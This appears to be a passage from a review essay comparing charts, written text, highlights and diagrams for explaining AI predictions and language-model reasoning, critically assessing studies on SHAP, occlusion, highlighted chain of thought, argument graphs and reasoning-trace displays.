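An occlusion value has a simpler meaning than a SHAP value. It gives the effect of changing one factor and leaving the rest alone, which is close to what many participants in the housing study wrongly expected SHAP charts to show. But occlusion values don't add up to the prediction. Joyce's six values add up to 108 percentage points, more than three times her total risk, because each factor matters much more when the others are present. For the house in the earlier example, occlusion would give +34 for rooms, +19 for location and −10 for crime. These add up to 43, but the estimate is 35 above the base value. The difference is the 8 that comes from having both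 rooms and location, which is counted in both values.

The researchers made three displays from these numbers: a bar chart of SHAP values, a bar chart of occlusion values, and a list of occlusion values in words. A typical line in the list was "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793% (relative to no difficulty swallowing)". A short guide to reading the numbers appeared above every display.

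Only comparing the occlusion chart with the occlusion text isolates the effect of form, because both contained the same six features, numbers and guide. The SHAP and occlusion charts had the same form but different numbers and guides. The SHAP chart and the occlusion text differed in both form and content, so a preference for the text could come from either.

Rago and colleagues did not include a text version of the SHAP explanation because they thought nobody could describe SHAP values in words both accurately and clearly. This is a real difficulty, but the chart shares it. A line such as "difficulty swallowing: +12 points" would be no harder to understand than a bar of length 12, and readers would need the guide to learn what the 12 meant in either case. Including this text as a fourth display would have shown whether text helps with SHAP values as well.

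### What the public and the medical students reported

The first study had 94 participants from the general public and the second had 69 medical students. Each person read about four patients, two with the SHAP chart and two with one of the occlusion displays. After each patient, they rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood the explanation and how much they trusted it.

| Average rating | SHAP chart | Occlusion chart | Occlusion text |
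|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Understanding, medical students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |
| Trust, public | 4.82 | 5.06 | 5.41 |
| Trust, medical students | unclear | 6.03 | 5.66 |

The paper gives 6.73 as the trust rating for SHAP charts. This is probably a misprint, because it would be the highest trust rating in the study, and Rago and colleagues report that SHAP charts had the lowest.

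Members of the public rated their understanding about one point higher with the occlusion text than with the chart of the same numbers (p = 0.03). Medical students rated the two almost equally, and neither group's trust differed significantly between text and chart. One of these four comparisons was therefore significant, but even if format made no difference, four independent tests would produce at least one result this strong about one time in nine. The comparison is also noisy because no participant saw both the occlusion chart and the text.

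Rago and colleagues conclude that form is often the critical factor, because both groups reported better understanding with the text than with the SHAP chart, while the occlusion chart had no significant advantage over the SHAP chart in either group. The public's results support this reasoning fairly well, since the estimated advantage over the SHAP chart was 0.80 points for the text and only 0.04 for the occlusion chart. For the students, it was 0.67 for the text and 0.51 for the occlusion chart. Only the text's advantage is statistically significant, but the two estimates are too close to show that the text did better than the occlusion chart.

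The public may have gained more from the text because some people find any graph hard to read, and medical students are probably used to graphs. The study didn't test anyone's skill with graphs, so this explanation is unconfirmed. The two groups also differed in age, education and knowledge of the symptoms.

These ratings all measure how well people felt they understood. The researchers also tested understanding directly by asking people to choose the meaning of a feature's percentage from four definitions, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. By the regression estimates, a typical member of the public chose correctly about 32 per cent of the time for SHAP and 24 per cent for occlusion. Medical students did so about 24 per cent of the time for SHAP and 39 per cent for occlusion. Only the medical students' result for occlusion was reliably above chance.

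One wrong definition was that the percentage is the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature. Readers could have ruled this out by adding up Joyce's occlusion values, because portions of a 31.9 per cent risk can't total 108. Few readers are likely to do this sum unprompted, whether the numbers appear next to bars or in sentences.

For this test, Rago and colleagues combined the answers for the occlusion chart and the occlusion text. They also asked which feature mattered most, using the question as an attention check. Most people in both groups answered correctly, but the researchers didn't report the results separately for the chart and the text. So the study doesn't show that people understood the text more accurately than the chart, only that some felt they did. The researchers cite a study by Nagendran and colleagues that found no correlation between how well people said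 they understood an explanation and how much it affected what they did.

The paper doesn't report reading times, though they would have been easy to record in an online survey. The text was also easy to read. Its six short lines were apparently in order of importance, so a reader could find the most important feature at the top without comparing numbers. In Larkin and Simon's terms, such a list already organises information by location, as a diagram does. A paragraph with the same numbers might have done worse.

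### Diagrams against run-on sentences

The largest time advantage for pictures comes from *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021), a study of a different kind of AI. It presents PolicyExplainer, a program that explains agents, which are systems that learn by trial and error what action to take in each situation. One of the agents drives a taxi around a grid of 25 squares to pick up a passenger and take them to a destination.

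PolicyExplainer trains a decision tree to imitate the agent's choices and shows which features led to a particular action. If the taxi moves south, the display might show that the positions of the taxi and the passenger determined the move. Like feature attributions, these explanations name the features that mattered, but they don't score them.

Ten computer science students compared this program with an existing method that answers in words. They worked through three examples of each type of question with both, and stopped when they thought they understood the agent's reasons.

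| Average time | PolicyExplainer | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agent do this? | 39.7 s | 97.8 s |
| Why didn't it do something else? | 58.5 s | 86.9 s |
| When does it do this? | 56.2 s | 55.8 s |

The text averages cover only the examples that people finished. Several times, participants gave up on the text because they found it too long and confusing, and one said the explanations "made no sense so I gave up". Mishra and colleagues warn that this skews the data. If participants abandoned the hardest texts, the averages make text look faster than it was, and the equal times for the third question may be misleading.

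The times measure how long students took to feel sure they had understood, and nobody checked whether they were right. A student who quickly reached a wrong conclusion would have looked like a fast reader.

The two programs also gave people different information. The text listed every condition under which the agent would act that way, so its sentences were long even for this simple task. PolicyExplainer selected the relevant features, and its users could also look at pictures of the grid and other panels. Four of the ten students said the visual explanations were more succinct, but a sentence such as "The taxi moved south because the passenger is further south" would have been succinct too. The study therefore shows only that a short, well-organised picture is better than a long, badly organised text.

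### Liking a chart and reading it correctly

All ten students preferred PolicyExplainer, but people don't always prefer the format they understand best. According to Rago and colleagues' summary, an experiment by Szymanski and colleagues (2021) found that laypeople preferred visual explanations to written ones but often misread the visual ones. A preference survey alone would therefore have favoured the format they understood less well.

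In *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making*, Robbemond and colleagues (2022) had 375 people judge the credibility of statements with an AI's help. Text and audio explanations were more effective than graphics. Pictures are supposed to help mainly by saving people from searching for the important part, which listeners can't skip to. Since audio still worked better than graphics, searching may not have been what made the task difficult.

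Trust is also distinct from understanding. Rago and colleagues also cite a study of automated financial advice by Bertrand and colleagues (2023), in which written attributions increased trust more than charts did, possibly because the text was simpler. The added trust could help or harm readers, depending on whether the advice was right. In another study they cite, on the risk from COVID-19, people found attribution charts easy to interpret, but there was no evidence that the charts increased their trust in the AI or their satisfaction with it.

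### Text next to a chart

A designer can also provide both a picture and a written explanation. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) used seven pictures from published research, including a LIME chart, two kinds of SHAP chart, a biography with highlighted words and a heatmap of a circuit board. Each picture was given to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, with some background on the task. The model wrote a six-part explanation covering the purpose of the AI, the type of picture, how to read it, what it showed in this case, an example or analogy, and the practical implication.

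The 128 participants rated all seven pictures both with and without the text, and half of them started with the text. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 without the text to 3.96 with it, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People who had rarely used explainable AI tools gained the most.

The researchers also recorded how long each page stayed open before people submitted their ratings. They had run the same study in October 2025 with 63 other people and texts by an older model, GPT-4o. The table gives median times in seconds for both samples. A beeswarm plot shows the SHAP values of many cases at once as coloured dots.

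| | 2026, picture only | 2026, with text | 2025, picture only | 2025, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven pictures | 21.4 | 22.7 | 21.4 | 41.1 |
| Highlighted biography | 60.8 | 43.0 | 51.3 | 92.5 |
| SHAP beeswarm plot | 15.6 | 17.9 | 16.1 | 30.7 |
| Circuit-board heatmap | 16.0 | 14.8 | 14.7 | 31.6 |

In the 2026 sample, the text added only 1.3 seconds to the median time, and the statistical model showed no significant difference. In the 2025 sample, it nearly doubled the time. Truss and colleagues have no explanation for the discrepancy and warn against assuming that text generally adds no time.

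The 2026 results may reflect how little of the text participants read. The explanation of the circuit-board heatmap has about 200 words, which would take some 50 seconds to read at an ordinary speed, but half the participants left that page in under 15 seconds, including the time they needed for two ratings. They can't have read the whole text, and many may have read hardly any of it. Fifty-three of the 128 participants also failed at least one of the attention and honesty checks, although the ratings showed the same pattern without them. The 2025 participants probably read more of what they were shown, though the older texts may also have been a different length.

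Ratings of understanding rose by similar amounts in the 2026 and 2025 samples (0.35 and 0.43 points), although the 2025 group spent far more extra time. If people can feel they understand a model better after skimming a few lines, the rating is a poor measure of what they learned. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding, and participants in their study did not have to answer any questions about what a picture showed.

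The text also contained information that was not in the picture. Readers of the circuit-board explanation learned that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent in an earlier study. This is a good reason to trust the system more, but it is unrelated to whether words are easier to read than colours. A fairer test would have given everyone the background facts and varied only the description of the picture.

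### Stories written from SHAP values

Some companies have started to give employees written explanations instead of charts. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, that looks for customers who pass on stolen money for criminals. A model scores each customer using 280 features, and TreeSHAP calculates how much each feature contributed to the score. The software then passes the ten largest SHAP values to a language model, which writes a short account of the warning signs for the analyst reviewing the case. The language model's instructions forbid it to mention any other feature.

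The bank's researchers write that waterfall plots require statistical literacy and slow analysts down, especially when they have hundreds of alerts a day. They built the system for this reason, but they give no reading times to support the claim. They also report that analysts found the written explanations less mentally demanding. Both claims deserve some weight because they come from people who know the work, but they are impressions. The analysts at this bank can investigate only about 100 cases a week, so a few seconds spent on a chart would make little difference to them.

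The paper does not show whether written accounts help analysts more than waterfall plots, because nobody compared analysts using each format for the same alerts. After the bank introduced written accounts, the share of alerts that turned out to be real cases rose from 61 to 89 per cent. But the bank replaced a set of fixed rules with a new model at the same time, and this could explain the entire improvement.

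There is better evidence that such accounts help people understand. Martens and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn SHAP values into short stories. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 per cent of general users in that study found the stories more convincing than the SHAP output alone. When tested, people who saw the stories also tended to understand the model's reasoning much better than people who saw the raw output. Unlike the ratings in the cancer study, this was an objective measure. But a story that connects the features and suggests why they matter contains more than the chart does, so its advantage could come from the added interpretation.

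Marusich and colleagues tested whether written explanations help people make better decisions. They had 320 people predict whether a person's income was above a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction. A quarter of them saw nothing else, and the others also saw a written explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations did not significantly change people's accuracy, but they led people to follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

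The experiment had no charts, so it can't show whether a chart would have caused less over-reliance. In an exploratory analysis, the more persuasive explanations also seemed to slow decisions down. The recorded times understate how long decisions took, because the text appeared word by word and the timer started only after the last word. Most people would have been reading before then.

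## Highlights and graphs for checking language-model answers

A language model often writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers a question. People can check the answer by looking for mistakes in this text, but it may be long, and most of it may be correct. Researchers have tried to speed up this checking by highlighting the facts that matter or by drawing the reasoning as a diagram.

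### What the colours and boxes stand for

These displays aren't feature attributions, though they look like the highlighted reviews and graphs in earlier sections. LIME scores a word by changing the text and running the model again, so its colours show a measurement. In highlighted chain of thought (HoT), the language model writes tags around certain facts as part of its answer, and software turns the tags into colours. HoT doesn't test whether removing a tagged fact would change the answer.

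The graphs differ from attributions in the same way. A structured attention graph records how confident a network was when parts of a photo were hidden. The graphs in this section contain statements written by a language model, with lines showing which statements support which. To test one such system, Graphionale, its developers picked wrong answers at random and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write the reasoning for them. Those graphs can't show what caused the answers, because the developers chose the answers before the model wrote the reasoning.

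Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, cite earlier research showing that a chain of thought can misrepresent what determined the model's answer. Finding a faulty step is still useful, whether or not it caused the answer. The experiments below therefore mostly test how well people can judge or follow the written reasoning. This is easier to establish than whether they understand the model.

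### How a model highlights its own answer

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, get a model to produce the tags by showing it examples:

1. The researchers tag 15 questions and answers by hand. In each question, they tag the key phrases without which nobody could answer it. In the answer, they tag the phrases that refer to the same facts.
2. GPT-4o answers eight questions from each set of problems and adds tags, using the 15 hand-tagged examples as a guide.
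3. The model under test receives these eight examples, a new question and a short instruction. It repeats the question with tags and then writes an answer with matching tags.
4. Software replaces the tags with coloured highlights, so that a reader can trace a figure in the answer back to the question.

Tagging also changes the reasoning that the colours display, and it affects the answer. Across most groups of tasks, five models were on average two to three percentage points more accurate with HoT than with an ordinary chain of thought. Part of the gain comes from repeating the question, which helps even without tags.

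To test the highlights on people, Nguyen and colleagues collected 120 tagged answers, half right and half wrong. Some were answers to arithmetic problems and the others to questions about a passage of text. The researchers then removed the tags to make 120 plain versions, for 240 cases in total. Because the tagged and plain versions have exactly the same words, the experiment is a cleaner test of visual form than most of the labelling experiments.

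Sixty-three students each judged ten answers as correct or incorrect. Each student saw either only highlighted answers or only plain ones. They had two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper.

| | Highlights | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.3 s | 62.4 s |
| Correct judgements, model right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Correct judgements, model wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

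People with highlights took about 15 seconds less than people with plain text, a reduction of 24 per cent. They also accepted more answers, both right and wrong. They accepted 45 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 28 per cent for people with plain text. For a set of answers that is half right and half wrong, the acceptance rates work out to about 65 per cent with highlights and 53 per cent with plain text.

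The loss of accuracy on wrong answers is better established than the gain on right ones. Individual scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 to 30 points. If the two groups were about equal in size, chance alone could easily produce a difference of six or seven points, which is more than the 5.7-point gain but much less than the 17.4-point loss.

The scoring rule may have exaggerated both differences. When someone ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded them as judging the model's answer "incorrect", which counted as a mistake if the answer was right and as a success if it was wrong. People with plain text were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often, which would have lowered their score on right answers and raised it on wrong ones. Without the number of timeouts, it is impossible to tell how much of the result this explains.

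The wrong answers that people accepted suggest why highlights can mislead. One question was how many field goals a football player had kicked in the last quarter. The model tagged two and missed a third, so a reader who followed the colours had no reason to look for it. Another was how much more money a man with 90 in savings needed for a music festival that cost 420, if a youth club paid a fifth of the cost. The model highlighted the right facts and calculated the club's share as 84, but did not subtract it, so it answered 330 instead of 246. Highlights make it quick to check that the model copied the facts correctly, but this mistake was in the calculation.

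### When the trade pays

Whether highlights improve people's judgement overall depends on how often the model is right. If *M* is the share of right answers, the overall share of correct judgements is

$$P = M \times H_{\text{right}} + (1-M) \times H_{\text{wrong}}$$

where the two *H* values are people's accuracy when the model is right and when it is wrong. For a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, highlights give 0.9 × 84.48 + 0.1 × 54.83 = 81.5 per cent.

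| Model is right | Highlights | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 81.5% | 78.2% |
| 50% of the time | 69.7% | 75.5% |

Highlights lead to more correct judgements than graphs when the model is right more than about 75 per cent of the time, and to fewer when it is right less often. Nguyen and colleagues made similar estimates for 17 sets of problems. On average, highlights did better by 3.3 points, because the models were right at least 80 per cent of the time on most of the sets. The models did much worse on a set of questions about spatial relations, and there the researchers estimated that highlights would reduce people's accuracy for all five models.

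Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones. Suppose people check 1,000 answers from the model that is right 90 per cent of the time. With highlights, they would save about four hours and reject about 140 right answers instead of 191, but they would accept about 45 wrong answers instead of 28. That is worthwhile for film trivia, but for drug doses, the 17 extra undetected errors could easily outweigh the benefits.

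Someone who accepted all 1,000 answers without reading them would be right 90 per cent of the time, more often than people with either display, but would catch none of the 100 errors. People with highlights would catch about 55 and people with plain text about 72. People check answers to catch errors, so when errors have serious consequences, the number caught matters more than overall accuracy.

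These calculations assume that people would judge answers as well outside the experiment as they did in it. Half of the answers in the study were wrong, which probably kept participants alert. People who use a model that is nearly always right may check less carefully, with or without highlights.

### The same argument as a graph and as text

*GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that draws a model's reasoning as an argument map. Each box contains a premise, an intermediate conclusion or the final answer, and lines of different colours show support and objection. Where it can, the software shortens each statement to two things and the relation between them, such as "5am–6am", "walking toward" and "Statue of Liberty". Readers can open and close branches, and point at a box to see the full sentence.

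The researchers added the short labels after ten people tried an early version. Some complained that reading whole sentences in the boxes felt like reading the text again.

For comparison, a language model turned the same argument maps into text with headings and bullet points, so the graph and the text had nearly the same content, as did the chart and the list of cancer risks. The main difference was that the text showed every sentence in full, while the graph showed most sentences only on request.

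Each of the experiment's 204 participants saw either graphs or text. About half solved verbal puzzles, such as working out when somebody could have visited a park from a list of their other activities. The rest solved picture puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. Everyone answered 15 questions, first alone and then again after seeing the model's reasoning. That reasoning led to a wrong answer on five of them.

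| Graph compared with text | Verbal puzzles | Picture puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong answer | 14.4 points less often | no significant difference |
| Replaced a wrong answer with the right one | 12.7 points more often | 23.3 points less often |
| Rejected a right answer | no significant difference | 18.6 points more often |
| Time per question | no significant difference | 28.2 s instead of 36.7 s |
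| Task load, on a 7-point scale | 0.53 higher | 0.94 higher |
| Satisfaction, on a 7-point scale | 0.76 lower | 0.74 higher |

Graphs helped people catch mistakes in verbal reasoning only on hard questions, where people followed wrong answers 19.9 points less often with graphs than with text. The graphs saved no time, and people found them more demanding than text. The improvement seems to have been concentrated among people who said they enjoyed hard thinking, but these people also became more likely to reject right answers.

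For picture puzzles, people were faster with the graphs and liked them better, but made worse decisions at both levels of difficulty. If Wang and colleagues had measured only time and satisfaction, they would have concluded that graphs suit picture puzzles and not verbal ones, the opposite of what the decisions show.

They explain the reversal by a mismatch between the graph and the task. A line between two boxes can represent a logical step in a verbal puzzle, but a picture puzzle requires the reader to compare shapes. The graph describes those shapes in statements about size or colour, which the reader must then match to the picture. This fits Larkin and Simon's view that a diagram helps only if it makes the right inferences easy.

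The graphs' short labels may have made them worse than the text, since a phrase such as "left size: M-S-L cycle" is harder to match with a drawing than a full sentence is. The mismatch between words and pictures can't fully explain the difference, because the text also described the shapes in words. More than a quarter of the people who saw text for the picture puzzles asked for marks on the picture itself.

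Wang and colleagues also suggest that the graphs gave people a false sense of understanding, which replaced real checking. The shorter times are consistent with this. But the clearest changes were that people rejected more right answers and found the right answer less often when the model was wrong. If the graphs had mainly made bad reasoning look credible, people should have followed wrong answers more often, but the evidence for that was not significant. Many people may have found the graphs hard to use and given up on them.

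In a study cited by Wang and colleagues, Delarue and colleagues (2024) explained an AI's recommendations to people, who considered graphs more usable and intuitive than displays of feature importance. But when the researchers tested people's understanding, text sometimes led to better results.

### Plain steps and more elaborate formats

The layout of written reasoning can matter even without boxes and lines. Lim and colleagues compared six ways of writing out an answer from GPT-5. They used only the 27 of 140 problems for which all six versions reached the right answer. For part of the experiment, they inserted one mistake, such as a wrong sum or a false premise, into some of the versions and asked people to find it.

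Each of the 50 participants saw one problem of this kind in all six formats, in random order. A false alarm means a participant reported a mistake in a correct version.

| Format | False alarms | Mistakes located | Ease of understanding (1–5) | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without reasoning | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.66 | 6% |
| Plain chain of thought | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 | 22% |
| Most common result of five chains | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.61 | 0% |
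| Plan, then solution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 | 26% |
| Series of smaller questions | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.08 | 14% |

The plain chain of thought had the fewest false alarms and the highest share of located mistakes, and people found it easiest to understand. More people preferred the version with a plan, although they located only 57 per cent of the mistakes in it. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences don't match what helps them check an answer.

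The evidence for this is thin. Thirteen people chose the plan as their favourite and 11 chose the plain chain, hardly a difference. Each format received at most 50 judgements, divided between correct and faulty versions. False-alarm rates of 7.7 and 19.2 per cent would match two and five false alarms out of 26. The gap in located mistakes, 95.5 against 57.1 per cent, is too large to dismiss because of the small numbers.

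Even that gap is hard to interpret, because participants saw the same problem six times and may have known the solution by the second or third version. The mistakes also weren't fully matched between formats, which makes the comparison less clear. For one of the three sets of problems, the researchers could insert mistakes only into the template and the series of smaller questions.

People most often chose the series of smaller questions as the best format for locating a mistake, and they did locate 90.5 per cent of the mistakes when using it. But they overlooked how often it led them to doubt correct reasoning.

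The website recorded how long people took on each item, but the published results don't include these times, so it is unknown whether people found mistakes in the plain chain quickly or read it more slowly and carefully than the others.

### A long trace with chapters

Some models write more reasoning than people want to read. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small model that produces over 15,000 tokens, or pieces of words, on an average mathematics question. The paper's system, ReTrace, uses a second language model to divide the reasoning into four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it and giving the final answer. The second model also writes a short summary of each phase and its parts.

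ReTrace shows the result in two ways. One fills the screen with four coloured blocks, one for each phase, which open to show their parts and then the original text. The other arranges the phases along a timeline, where a longer section means more steps. The researchers had also drawn the phases as nodes and links, as in an argument map, but dropped this version after four experts tried it. In long traces, the links crossed, and searching for the next node was no easier than reading top to bottom or left to right.

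Eighteen people then used the blocks, the timeline and the original text, each display for a different problem, with no time limit. For each problem, they answered nine questions about the reasoning. Their answers included a summary of the model's strategy, which two researchers graded from 0 to 2 without knowing which display the person had used.

| Median, unless stated otherwise | Blocks | Timeline | Original text |
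|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of summary (0–2) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Error in estimating the share of checking, in points | 0.3 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| Workload (0–100) | 12.5 | 15.0 | 20.5 |
| People who judged the model's answer correctly | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

Both displays seemed to make the reasoning easier to follow. The blocks significantly reduced the workload, and people rated the timeline significantly easier to use than the original text. Seventeen of the 18 participants preferred one of the two displays. But neither display significantly reduced the time people took. Felder and colleagues think participants spent time exploring the unfamiliar displays, or that clicking and opening boxes took up the time they saved on reading.

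The displays also gave people some of the answers. Both showed the share of steps in each phase, so people could read off how much of the reasoning was checking instead of estimating it. The short summaries must also have helped people write their own. People with the original text had neither the shares nor the summaries, so the study compares original text with a prepared digest as much as it compares text with pictures.

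The displays made no difference when people had to judge whether the model's answer was right, but participants could solve the problems without them. For example, one problem asked how many clips a girl had sold in two months if she sold 48 in the first and half as many in the second. The study therefore can't show whether ReTrace would help with an answer that is hard to check.

One participant compared the original text to "a book without chapters" and the displays to a book with them. Headings can provide that structure without a diagram. A plain document with four headings, the same summaries and the share of checking printed at the top would have needed less clicking. Comparing it with the displays would have tested whether the blocks and the timeline add anything.
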